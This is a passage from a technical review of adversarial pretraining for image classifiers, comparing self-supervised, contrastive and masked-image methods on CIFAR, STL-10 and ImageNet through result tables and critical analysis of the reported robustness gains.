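Full adversarial fine-tuning keeps the network robust but seems to remove most of the differences between backbones. With fixed blocks, the best task was 12.5 points ahead of the worst. After full fine-tuning, the gap was only 1.4 points, and Selfie had overtaken Rotation. Fan and colleagues similarly argue that updating all the weights makes the advantage of robust pretraining less significant.

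The experiment with random smoothing shows the same pattern:

| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in pretraining, blocks fixed | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
| Random noise in pretraining, blocks fixed | 30.57% | 34.23% | 33.84% |
| Attack in pretraining, full fine-tuning | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |
| Random noise in pretraining, full fine-tuning | 50.23% | 51.25% | 50.94% |

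All four rows use adversarial fine-tuning. The attack gave almost 11 points more than random noise when the Rotation blocks were fixed, but slightly less than noise under full fine-tuning. This comparison partly compensates for the missing combination of a standard backbone and partial fine-tuning, where robust pretraining would probably have helped most.

The learning rate may partly explain why so little of the difference remained. Chen and colleagues started every fine-tuning run at 0.1, the usual rate for training from random weights, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned at 0.001. Large early updates could have overwritten much of what the three blocks had learned. The randomly initialized last block may have made this worse by sending poor gradients to the pretrained blocks at first. So we can infer little from the grid about gentler fine-tuning, or about transferring all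 of a backbone's layers.

### Pretraining on several tasks at once

The three tasks led to similar robust accuracies, but the resulting networks had partly different weaknesses. Chen and colleagues built adversarial examples against the Selfie network and tested them on the other two. The Rotation network misclassified 38.9% of them and the Jigsaw network 39.0%. About 14% of the examples that transferred worked on only the Rotation network, and another 14% worked on only the Jigsaw network. This suggested that combining the tasks might help.

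They first combined them in pretraining. The three tasks shared the first three blocks, and each had its own branch on top and its own perturbation δᵢ. The attack maximised

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} L_i(\theta, x+\delta_i) + \lambda \log\det(G^\top G)$$

where Lᵢ is the loss on task i, and the columns of G are the gradients of the three losses with respect to their perturbations, each scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 when the gradients are at right angles to one another and approaches 0 as they line up, so its logarithm runs from 0 down to minus infinity. The extra term therefore rewards the attack for pushing in three different directions. The weight λ controls how much this counts.

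| Adversarial pretraining task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie alone | 86.02% | 51.05% |
| All three, λ = 0 | 84.44% | 49.53% |
| All three, with the diversity term | 83.00% | 52.22% |

Summing the three losses gave a worse result than Selfie alone. With the diversity term, robust accuracy was 52.22%, 1.17 points above Selfie's, but clean accuracy was 3.02 points below. It is hard to call this progress, since adversarial training can usually be tuned to raise one kind of accuracy while lowering the other, as with β in TRADES. Chen and colleagues also don't report results for standard pretraining on all three tasks, which might have done as well.

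Averaging the predictions of three separately fine-tuned networks, one for each task, worked better. The ensemble reached 86.04% clean accuracy and 54.64% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% to 53.83% robust accuracy for pairs of networks. But it requires training three networks and running all of them on every image. We also can't credit the extra 3.59 points to robust pretraining without a comparison to an ensemble of three networks that start from standard backbones, or from random weights with different seeds.

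The ensemble is also the only one of these models that RobustBench lists. It ranks 71st, with 51.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points lower than under PGD. A single ResNet-18 from 2022, trained without extra images, ranks one place higher with 52.48%.

A drop of this size is normal. Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 non-random models they tested. But the drop varies between models. It was 2.5 points for the adversarially pretrained network of 2019 and 4.6 points for Rice and colleagues' early-stopped one. The two backbones in Chen and colleagues' grid differ by at most 1.33 points, so a stronger attack could change their order.

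### More images for pretraining

Chen and colleagues also tried larger pretraining sets, drawing 30,000, 50,000 and 150,000 images in CIFAR-10's ten classes from 80 Million Tiny Images. They pretrained adversarially on each set, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 as before.

| Pretraining images | Robust accuracy, blocks fixed | Robust accuracy, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30.00% | 49.64% |
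| 50,000 | 30.42% | 49.66% |
| 150,000 | 30.24% | 50.61% |

They describe this as steady growth and expect more unlabelled images to keep improving the result, but the evidence for that is thin. Using five times as many images added 0.97 points after full fine-tuning and almost nothing with the blocks fixed, where a better backbone should have been easiest to see. Even the network pretrained on 150,000 images was slightly less robust than the networks given standard Rotation and Jigsaw pretraining on CIFAR-10 alone.

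Extra images seem to help much more in the adversarial training run itself. Adding 500,000 of them raised the robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 by 6.5 points. The comparison is rough because that set was more than three times as large as Chen and colleagues' largest.

### Self-supervision during adversarial training

The self-supervised task can also be used without pretraining, as a second loss alongside the classification loss during adversarial training. Hendrycks and others proposed this in 2019, using rotation prediction. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own adversarial Rotation pretraining, which gave 1.97 points more clean accuracy but 0.74 points less robust accuracy under PGD. The pretrained network did better by 1.03 to 6.53 points on 12 other kinds of attack not used in training. This may be a real advantage of pretraining, but the comparison didn't include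 a backbone with standard pretraining, so it can't show whether pretraining has to be adversarial.

Kucer and colleagues combined the two approaches. They pretrained a ResNet-18 adversarially with a self-supervised task and then trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10, with or without the rotation loss. In one version of the pretraining, the attack had the usual ℓ∞ limit. In the other it had an ℓ2 limit, which restricts the overall size of the perturbation. These are the robust accuracies under 20-step PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

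| Starting weights | Classification loss only | With the rotation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.01% | 48.11% |
| Adversarial pretraining, ℓ∞ attack | 43.70% | 47.16% |
| Adversarial pretraining, ℓ2 attack | 45.91% | 47.37% |

Kucer and colleagues report a benefit from adversarial pretraining, as Chen and colleagues did, but only the ℓ2 version helped, by 1.9 points. The ℓ∞ version ended 0.31 points below random weights. Chen and colleagues had used ℓ∞ pretraining and gained 2.4 to 3.8 points over random weights, but that gain didn't reappear on this smaller network. The rotation loss added 4.1 points to training from random weights, and with it, both kinds of pretraining slightly lowered robust accuracy.

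## Adversarial contrastive and masked-image pretraining, 2020 to 2026

Contrastive learning looked like a better match for adversarial training than Rotation, Jigsaw and Selfie because it comes closer to requiring nearly identical images to have nearly identical features. The other three train a network to solve puzzles, which doesn't directly require this. In 2020, adding an attack to contrastive pretraining raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.85 points after full adversarial fine-tuning. Later methods produced much more robust fixed backbones, but most of their advantage disappeared when researchers adversarially trained the whole network on all of CIFAR's labels.

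### Contrastive learning and how to attack it

SimCLR, the contrastive method behind most of this work, makes two random views of every image in a batch by cropping it and changing its colours. For two views x₁ and x₂ of the same image, the loss is

$$\ell(x_1,x_2) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_1),f(x_2))/t)}{\sum_{x \neq x_1}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_1),f(x))/t)}$$

plus the same term with x₁ and x₂ swapped. Here f(x) is the list of features that the network outputs for a view, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The sum runs over all the other views in the batch, so with 512 images it has 1,023 terms. The temperature t sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and dissimilar views. Training lowers the loss by pulling the two views of one image together and pushing the views of other images away.

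The attack does the opposite. It looks for perturbations within the budget that push apart the features of the two views:

$$\max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\,\|\delta_2\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x_1+\delta_1,\; x_2+\delta_2)$$

PGD can solve this approximately, as it does for a classifier. The weight update then pulls the attacked views back together.

### Adversarial Contrastive Learning

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (ACL), tried three ways of mixing clean and attacked views. The first attacks both views, and the second attacks only one. The third, called dual stream, uses a clean pair and an attacked copy of that pair, and adds the contrastive losses of the two pairs with equal weight. Dual stream worked best, and "ACL" usually refers to this version.

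Batch normalisation layers rescale features by their mean and spread across the batch, so they work poorly when a batch mixes clean and attacked images, which have different statistics. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave each kind of image its own normalisation parameters and shared all the other weights. When they froze an ACL backbone and adversarially trained a linear head on it, robust accuracy was 44.2% with the parameters for attacked images but only 0.3% with those for clean images.

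For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs with a five-step attack, then fine-tuned the whole network for 25 epochs with the TRADES loss. They chose the checkpoint by robust accuracy on held-out images, which is a better rule than clean accuracy, which Chen and colleagues used. All the robust accuracies below are under PGD, as they did not use AutoAttack.

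| Starting weights | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.90% | 49.36% | 49.12% | 23.07% |
| Adversarial Selfie | 80.05% | 49.83% | 54.63% | 24.75% |
| Standard SimCLR | 81.57% | 49.97% | – | – |
| ACL, both views attacked | 78.68% | 50.12% | – | – |
| ACL, one view attacked | 80.82% | 52.11% | – | – |
| ACL, dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% | 56.77% | 28.33% |

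On CIFAR-10, pretraining adds 0.61 points and robust pretraining adds 2.85 points. This reverses the pattern in Chen and colleagues' grid, where standard pretraining accounted for nearly all the improvement. The Selfie backbone, which was 3.83 points better than random weights in that grid, is only 0.47 points better here.

The 2.85-point gap may partly reflect the short fine-tuning. The network that started from random weights needed 75 epochs to reach 47.4% robust accuracy, which the ACL network reached after one. If the SimCLR backbone had only the default 25 epochs, it had to learn all of its robustness in a third of that time. A longer run might have closed some of the gap, but Jiang and colleagues did not report one. On a larger network, a Wide ResNet 34-10, starting from ACL was only 1.26 points better than starting from random weights (56.72% compared with 55.46%), and there is no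 SimCLR result for that network.

Starting from pretrained weights can also make results worse. With a single set of normalisation parameters, the dual-stream network reached 40.1% after 25 epochs of full fine-tuning, and the version with one attacked view reached 35.6%. Both results are far below those from starting with random weights.

ACL pretraining also takes a lot of computation. Fan and colleagues measured about 35 hours for it, compared with just under four hours for 200 epochs of supervised adversarial training and just under one hour for full adversarial fine-tuning. At those rates, an ACL backbone would save computation only after being reused for about 12 target tasks of CIFAR's size.

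### AdvCL and its pseudo-labels

Fan and colleagues wanted a backbone so robust that nobody would need to fine-tune it adversarially. Their method, AdvCL, changes ACL in three ways.

First, Fan and colleagues' method attacks the original image instead of its cropped and recoloured views, because an attacker at test time perturbs whole images. Second, it adds a high-frequency view, which removes the smooth parts and keeps the fine detail, where attacks tend to concentrate. The method makes this view by taking the Fourier transform of the image, deleting every frequency within a radius of 8 from the centre, and transforming the result back.

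The third change brings in a classification task. A separate network, pretrained with SimCLR on ImageNet, turns each training image into features, and k-means clustering sorts the images into groups. The group number c then serves as a pseudo-label. The full objective for an image x is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell(x_1, x_2, x+\delta, x_h) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta', c)$$

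where x_h is the high-frequency view, the first loss sums over all pairs of the four views, and λ is 0.2. The second term is the same as supervised adversarial training except that a clustering algorithm made the labels. Fan and colleagues average it over clusterings into 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 groups.

Most of the improvement in Fan and colleagues' method came from attacking the original image instead of the two altered views. With a fixed backbone and an ordinary linear head, this change raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 43.5% to 50.2%. The high-frequency view added only about 0.3 points. Removing pseudo-labels from the full method lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 48.9%.

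PGD exaggerates AdvCL's lead over ACL, which was 7.6 points under PGD but 3.4 under AutoAttack in the same setting. AdvCL also benefited from extra data, because its clustering network was trained on ImageNet. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) replaced that network with one trained only on CIFAR-10, and AdvCL's AutoAttack accuracy fell from 42.6% to 37.5%, about the same as ACL's. This is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' own test, in which clusters from CIFAR-10 features worked almost as well as those from ImageNet, though they ran that test only under PGD.

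### Weakening the augmentation over time

Luo and colleagues traced much of ACL's weakness to the cropping and recolouring of training images. Contrastive learning needs strong changes to the images, or the task becomes too easy to teach the network much. But a crop may keep as little as a tenth of the image, so the network learns to resist attacks on pictures that look unlike the test images. Some crops are entirely black or white, so no classifier can tell which class they came from.

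The DynACL method starts with full-strength augmentation and weakens it every 50 epochs until almost nothing but horizontal flipping remains. Meanwhile, it shifts weight from the loss on clean views to the loss on attacked views. A variant, DynACL++, adds a short final stage that clusters the training images, trains a head to predict each image's cluster, and then trains the whole network adversarially on the same cluster labels for 25 epochs.

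Adversarial contrastive pretraining doesn't seem to suffer from robust overfitting. Luo and colleagues ran one such method, DynACL, for up to 2,000 epochs, and robust accuracy on test images kept rising. With supervised adversarial training, it eventually fell by 12 points.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, added a penalty called AIR to ACL and DynACL. AIR measures how similar an attacked view is to its clean version and to the original image, and penalises the network if these similarities depend on the random crop or colour change used to create the view.

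### What remains after full fine-tuning

Luo and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 after three kinds of training: a linear head trained on clean images, a linear head trained on attacked images, and full adversarial fine-tuning. All figures are AutoAttack accuracies for a ResNet-18. RoCL is a similar contrastive method that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020.

| Pretraining on CIFAR-10 | Standard linear head | Adversarial linear head | Full adversarial fine-tuning |
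|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23% | 47.00% | 48.96% |
| RoCL | 26.12% | 29.69% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 37.62% | 40.91% | 49.46% |
| AdvCL, clusters from CIFAR-10 | 37.46% | 37.28% | 48.58% |
| AdvCL, clusters from ImageNet | 42.57% | 42.54% | 49.97% |
| DynACL | 45.04% | 45.72% | 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | 46.46% | 47.95% | 50.31% |

The differences between methods shrink a great deal after full fine-tuning. Excluding RoCL, the self-supervised methods span 9.0 points with a standard head, 10.7 with an adversarial head and 2.0 after full fine-tuning. DynACL's lead over ACL falls from 7.4 points to 1.1. Pretraining may not account for all of that remaining lead, because Luo and colleagues generated the attacks slightly differently when they fine-tuned DynACL.

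The difference between results with a standard head and after full fine-tuning is largest for Chen and colleagues' pretraining on three puzzles at once. Fan and colleagues measured 16.07% for it with a standard head, 26.5 points behind AdvCL, and 48.13% after full fine-tuning, 1.6 points behind.

Part of the apparent advantage of self-supervised pretraining with ACL and DynACL over supervised adversarial training probably comes from the TRADES loss, which these methods all use in their last stage. The supervised network in the first row scored 46.23%, and 25 more epochs with TRADES raised this to 48.96%, while its clean accuracy fell from 84.35% to 80.23%.

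For CIFAR-100, the AutoAttack figures come from two groups:

| Pretraining on CIFAR-100 | Measured by | Standard linear head | Adversarial linear head | Full adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | Fan and colleagues | 19.53% | – | 21.61% |
| Three puzzles at once | Fan and colleagues | 4.17% | – | 22.53% |
| RoCL | Fan and colleagues | 8.66% | – | 22.38% |
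| ACL | Fan and colleagues | 16.33% | – | 23.63% |
| AdvCL | Fan and colleagues | 19.78% | – | 24.72% |
| ACL | Xu and colleagues | 15.78% | 17.36% | 24.16% |
| DynACL | Xu and colleagues | 19.31% | 20.30% | 24.70% |
| DynACL with AIR | Xu and colleagues | 20.45% | 21.23% | 25.34% |

The pattern is the same: a range of about 16 points among the self-supervised methods becomes one of 3 points.

The remaining differences are about as large as the disagreements between laboratories. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues measured 47.88% for RoCL and 46.19% for the supervised backbone, each almost three points from Luo and colleagues' figure. ACL's results agree much more closely, at 49.3% to 49.5% in all three papers. Xu and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run three times and found standard deviations of at most 0.3 points, but every repeat started from the same pretrained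 backbone. AIR improved DynACL by 0.08 points on CIFAR-10, which is well within the noise.

None of these AutoAttack comparisons includes a standard SimCLR backbone with full adversarial fine-tuning, so the only evidence that robust contrastive pretraining helps is the 2.85-point gain that Jiang and colleagues reported under PGD. A better training recipe may matter as much, since the 2022 ResNet-18 on RobustBench reaches 52.48%, about two points above the best network in the CIFAR-10 table.

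### How similar the networks become

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, examined the internal representations of a ResNet-50 trained in three ways: with contrastive learning, with a supervised version that uses labels to choose which images belong together, and with ordinary classification. Full adversarial fine-tuning made the contrastive network much more robust but hardly changed the two trained with labels.

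Their results suggest this is because the backbone learned during pretraining to resist attacks on the contrastive loss, which are different from the attacks that matter in classification. They attacked an adversarially pretrained contrastive network with a standard linear head on CIFAR-10, using PGD with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 65.9% when the attack maximised the contrastive loss, but only 11.9% when it maximised the classification loss. Their contrastive network was unusually weak, probably because they pretrained it for 200 epochs instead of 1,000, so the gap may be smaller for ACL.

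Ghofrani and colleagues also compared features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two sets of features are. In ordinary networks, the features of clean and attacked images diverged, especially in the last layers. Adversarial pretraining removed most of this divergence, but in the contrastive network the similarity still dipped in the middle layers. Full adversarial fine-tuning reduced this dip.

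Ghofrani and colleagues then compared networks with one another. The three learning methods led to very different features in all but the early layers, but adversarial training made the features much more alike, which they describe as convergence towards a universal set. This fits the shrinking differences in accuracy. But the claim is about adversarial training in general, so it doesn't show that full fine-tuning erases what was distinctive about each backbone.

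### Few labels

Pretraining helps far more when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues kept the labels of 10% or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and used the rest as unlabelled data:

1. Pretrain on all the images without labels.
2. Fine-tune on the labelled images with ordinary training, and use the result to label the rest.
3. Return to the pretrained weights and train adversarially on all the images.

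They compared ACL with Selfie and with UAT++, a method from *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that uses no pretraining. These are accuracies under PGD:

| Labels kept | UAT++ | Selfie | ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.43% | 50.37% | 51.09% |
| 1% | 30.46% | 37.75% | 50.67% |

ACL performed almost as well with 500 labels as with 5,000, while the other two methods collapsed. The result also holds under AutoAttack. With 1% of the labels, Luo and colleagues measured accuracies of 45.65% for ACL and 46.95% for DynACL++, about three to four points lower than with all the labels.

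However, most of this advantage seems to come from better pseudo-labels. With 1% of the labels, step 2 labelled 86.7% of the training images correctly after ACL pretraining, compared with 46.8% after Selfie and 37.7% with UAT++. As in Carmon and colleagues' self-training, the labelling network needn't be robust, so a standard SimCLR backbone might have produced equally good labels, but Jiang and colleagues didn't try one here.

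STL-10 also tests this situation, since it has only 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones. Luo and colleagues' supervised adversarial training reached 29.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, while DynACL++ with a standard head reached 47.2%. With so few labels, freezing a robust backbone can be better than fine-tuning it. Xu and colleagues tested DynACL and DynACL++, each with and without AIR. When they trained only an adversarial head, the four were within 1.2 points of one another. Full adversarial fine-tuning widened the range to 6.3 points and made all four less robust. DynACL++ lost the most, falling from 48.1% to 41.8%.

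### A change of dataset

In most of these experiments, pretraining and fine-tuning used the same images. In practice, people usually want to reuse a backbone on a new dataset. Xu and colleagues tested this under AutoAttack, with adversarial training of either the head or the whole network:

| Target | Pretrained on | ACL, head | ACL, whole network | DynACL, head | DynACL, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
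| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 40.61% | 49.42% | 45.65% | 50.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 26.92% | 44.07% | 28.92% | 47.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 17.36% | 24.16% | 20.30% | 24.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 11.09% | 22.67% | 11.92% | 24.17% |
| STL-10 | STL-10 | 38.10% | 43.21% | 47.69% | 45.64% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 27.17% | 32.66% | 29.13% | 35.25% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 24.46% | 28.76% | 26.24% | 31.17% |

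A pretrained backbone transfers poorly to a new dataset when only the head is trained. In that setting, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14 to 17 points lower after pretraining on CIFAR-100 than after pretraining on CIFAR-10 itself. Full fine-tuning recovered most of this loss, but only to about the level of supervised adversarial training without pretraining, which Luo and colleagues put at 46.23% on CIFAR-10 and 23.27% on CIFAR-100. ACL ended below both figures, and DynACL only about one point above them.

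Poor tuning probably isn't the reason. Xu and colleagues also used a method that sets the learning rate and other hyperparameters automatically, and it raised accuracy on STL-10 after full fine-tuning by at most 0.3 points.

Backbones pretrained with labels transferred about as well as those pretrained without them. Fan and colleagues transferred backbones from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 by adversarially fine-tuning all the weights. AutoAttack accuracy was 33.1% after supervised adversarial pretraining, 32.5% after ACL and 34.7% after AdvCL. All these source datasets are small, so the results provide little evidence about robust backbones pretrained on ImageNet.

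### Attacking masked images

Vision transformers often learn instead by masked image modelling, in which the network sees part of an image and has to fill in the rest. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) turned this into adversarial pretraining in *MIMIR*. They hide 75% of an image's patches at random and perturb the visible ones to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. An encoder turns the perturbed patches into features z, and a small decoder tries to reconstruct the original, unperturbed image from them. To succeed, the encoder has to ignore the perturbation. The encoder processes only a quarter of the patches, so each pass takes much less computation than a pass over the whole image.

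The loss is

$$\|x - x_{re}\|^2 + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z)$$

up to a constant factor in the first term, where x_re is the reconstruction. The second term is the mutual information between the attacked image and its features, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Penalising it pushes the encoder to discard information, while the reconstruction error keeps it from discarding what it needs to recover the clean image.

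Xu, Yu and colleagues report better clean and robust accuracy than earlier adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, and they follow RobustBench's evaluation on ImageNet. Showing a gain from robust pretraining, however, requires a comparison with ordinary masked-image pretraining.

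## Starting ImageNet adversarial training from ordinary weights, 2023 and after

Pretraining can help adversarial training a great deal even when data is plentiful. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10, where a shortage of data could explain the benefit. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that starting adversarial training from standard classifiers instead of random weights raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points after 50 epochs. However, networks that other groups trained from random weights for 300 epochs came close to the paper's best results. Starting from a standard classifier therefore seems to save computation more than it raises the final accuracy.

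### The experiment

Singh and colleagues downloaded classifiers already trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, then trained them adversarially on the same images, so extra data can't explain any gain. The same is true of Chen and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and each update used two steps of APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. They tested with the full AutoAttack on the 5,000 validation images that RobustBench uses.

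Singh and colleagues compared three small networks. ViT-S is a vision transformer, ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network, and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the layout of a transformer but uses convolutions in place of attention. They tested each network in its original form, which cuts the image into patches with a single layer, and with a "convolutional stem", a few small convolutional layers that shrink the image gradually. Nobody had published weights for the versions with a stem, so they attached a randomly initialized stem to the downloaded weights and gave the whole network 100 epochs of standard training before adversarial training.

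They then changed the training recipe one step at a time. Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Network | Random weights, 50 epochs | Standard weights, 50 epochs | With heavy augmentation | With 300 epochs as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 / 64.0 | 41.6 / 69.4 | 46.5 / 71.0 | 48.6 / 72.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T, stem | 37.6 / 64.2 | 42.2 / 69.1 | 47.5 / 69.1 | 49.5 / 72.7 |
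| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 / 60.5 | 38.9 / 68.0 | 38.5 / 64.5 | 44.2 / 69.0 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, stem | 33.5 / 62.1 | 41.8 / 69.5 | 42.1 / 69.5 | 45.9 / 70.2 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 / 61.5 | 39.1 / 66.8 | 39.2 / 65.2 | 44.0 / 69.2 |
| ViT-S, stem | 34.4 / 62.8 | 44.3 / 71.2 | 44.0 / 69.9 | 48.1 / 72.5 |

The gain in robust accuracy from pretraining is the difference between the first two columns of results. It is about 4.5 points for the ConvNeXt-T networks and 7.2 to 9.9 points for the others, which are harder to train. Clean accuracy also rose, by 4.9 to 8.4 points.

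### Why a non-robust start helps

A standard classifier has no adversarial robustness to transfer. Singh and colleagues instead attribute the gain from starting with its weights to easier optimisation. Adversarial training on ImageNet sometimes fails completely, and a network that already has low loss on clean images gets through the early part of training more easily.

Their best evidence for this comes from heavy augmentation, which applies random edits to the training images, erases random regions, blends pairs of images and pastes pieces of one image into another. Earlier groups had found that it made adversarial training collapse for transformers and diverge for ConvNeXt. Singh and colleagues also failed when they tried to train a ConvNeXt this way from random weights. When they started from standard weights, they could use heavy augmentation from the first epoch, and the robust accuracy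 of the two ConvNeXt-T networks rose by about another five points. The column for the standard start therefore understates its benefit for these networks.

Pretrained weights aren't the only remedy, though. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal had trained a larger transformer, ViT-B, with heavy augmentation and no pretrained weights. Singh and colleagues point out that this run lasted 300 epochs, so the learning rate could rise more slowly at the start.

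If starting from standard weights mostly makes optimisation easier, a better standard classifier shouldn't add much. Singh and colleagues tried weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k has around 13 million images, ten times as many as the smaller ImageNet, but the larger dataset made little difference. Compared with weights from the smaller one, robust accuracy changed by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T and −0.4 for ViT-B after 50 epochs of adversarial training, and by −0.3 for ConvNeXt-T after 300.

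### Longer training from random weights

Singh and colleagues extended training to 300 epochs only for the runs that began from standard weights. Their table therefore can't show whether the gain from pretraining lasts, but other groups' networks provide rough evidence. Liu, Dong and others trained the ConvNeXt models below from random weights, and Rebuffi and colleagues trained the ViT-B. Singh and colleagues trained the rest.

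| Network | Start | Epochs | Attack steps | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Random | 300 | 3 | 55.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, stem | Standard | 250 | 3 | 56.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Standard | 50 | 2 | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, no stem | Random | 300 | 3 | 58.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, stem | Standard | 100 | 3 | 57.7% |
| ViT-B | Random | 300 | 2 | 53.5% |
| ViT-B, stem | Standard | 250 | 2 | 54.7% |
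| ViT-B | Standard | 50 | 2 | 50.0% |

With long training, the two ConvNeXt-B networks are only half a point apart. The stem can't have offset a larger difference, because it changed ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points in a 50-epoch comparison.

The saving in computation is much clearer. By the K+1 rule, the 50-epoch ConvNeXt-B needed 150 passes per training image and the 300-epoch one needed 1,200. The shorter run used an eighth of the computation, and the resulting network was only 1.5 points less robust. ViT-B lost more from the short schedule, about 3.5 points. These counts exclude the standard pretraining, which doesn't have to be repeated by anyone who can download the weights.

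This looks a lot like He et al.'s result for object detection, where pretraining only saved time. Training recipes differ between groups, so a gap of half a point in either direction means little.

### Do transformers need pretraining, and is a short fine-tune enough?

Earlier work suggested that vision transformers need pretraining for adversarial training to work at all. According to the MIMIR paper by Xu, Yu and colleagues, Mo and others found in 2022 that a ViT-B without pretraining stayed below 30% robust accuracy. Xu, Yu and colleagues saw the same on CIFAR-10, where a ViT-S reached 26.2% under AutoAttack when trained from random weights for 300 epochs, and 53.2% after MIMIR pretraining and 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning.

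This seems to hold when data are scarce, but not for transformers in general, since the ViT-B reached 53.5% on ImageNet from random weights. Singh and colleagues note that Mo and others studied the question only on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and that some of their conclusions don't carry over. For example, Mo and others found no benefit from longer training, but going from 50 to 300 epochs on ImageNet added 2.0 to 5.7 points.

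*A Simple Fine-Tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) proposed making a standard network robust with a short adversarial fine-tune. Singh and colleagues object that such short runs had not matched the robustness of full adversarial training, and ImageNet results support their objection. Mo and others adversarially fine-tuned a Swin-B, a transformer that works on local windows of the image, for ten epochs and reached 38.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Liu and others trained a Swin-B from random weights for 300 epochs and reached 56.2%. The recipes differ in other ways too, but those differences probably don't explain a gap of almost 18 points. On ImageNet, fifty epochs from standard weights can come close to full training, but ten seem to be too few. On small target datasets, starting from standard weights can fail even with longer training.

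### A robust start on the same images

Singh and colleagues started from robust weights only when they trained their finished networks further, at a budget of 8/255 or on other datasets, and they did not compare this with starting from ordinary weights. Xu, Yu and colleagues provide the nearest comparison, setting their own ImageNet results beside those of Singh and colleagues' networks. They pretrained with their method, MIMIR, for 800 epochs on the same ImageNet images, using a one-step attack and no labels. They then fine-tuned adversarially for 300 epochs, or 250 for the standard ViT-B with a stem. The ranges cover MIMIR with and without pretraining of the stem.

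| Network | Standard start | MIMIR start |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 46.1% |
| ViT-B | 50.3% | 54.3% |
| ViT-S, stem | 48.1% | 48.1–48.4% |
| ViT-B, stem | 54.7% | 54.0–55.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 48.8% |

Starting from robust weights was two to four points better for plain transformers but made almost no difference for the other networks. The four-point gap for ViT-B is doubtful because the baseline looks too low. Singh and colleagues had already reached 50.0% with a ViT-B after 50 epochs, and all six of their small networks gained at least two points from training for 300 epochs. The ViT-B trained from random weights also beat this baseline.

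Even the two-point gap for ViT-S isn't purely due to robust pretraining, since the standard networks had learned to classify images and the MIMIR ones to fill in missing patches. Xu, Yu and colleagues also ran an ablation that changes the starting point step by step, from a standard classifier to standard masked-image pretraining, then to an adversarial version of that pretraining, and finally to full MIMIR, which they report did best.

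### Cheap adversarial pretraining, then a short strong stage

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, put the attack into both stages but made the long one cheap. Their method, AdvXL, works as follows:

1. Train adversarially for 200 epochs on images shrunk to 112×112 pixels, with one attack step per update.
2. Train for another 20 epochs on full 224×224 images, with three attack steps.

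A small image has a quarter of the pixels, so a transformer splits it into a quarter as many patches and each pass takes about a quarter of the computation. The second stage takes around 60% as much computation as the first. These are results for a ViT-B on ImageNet, under 20-step PGD at 4/255:

| First-stage image size | Second stage | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | Yes | 75.5% | 54.5% |
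| 160 | Yes | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 160 | No | 74.4% | 43.2% |
| 112 | Yes | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 112 | No | 68.5% | 39.3% |

With 112-pixel images, the short second stage added 13.2 points of robust accuracy. Spending the same computation on a longer first stage gave much worse results. Part of the improvement must come from the change in image size, since the network without a second stage had never trained on full-sized images.

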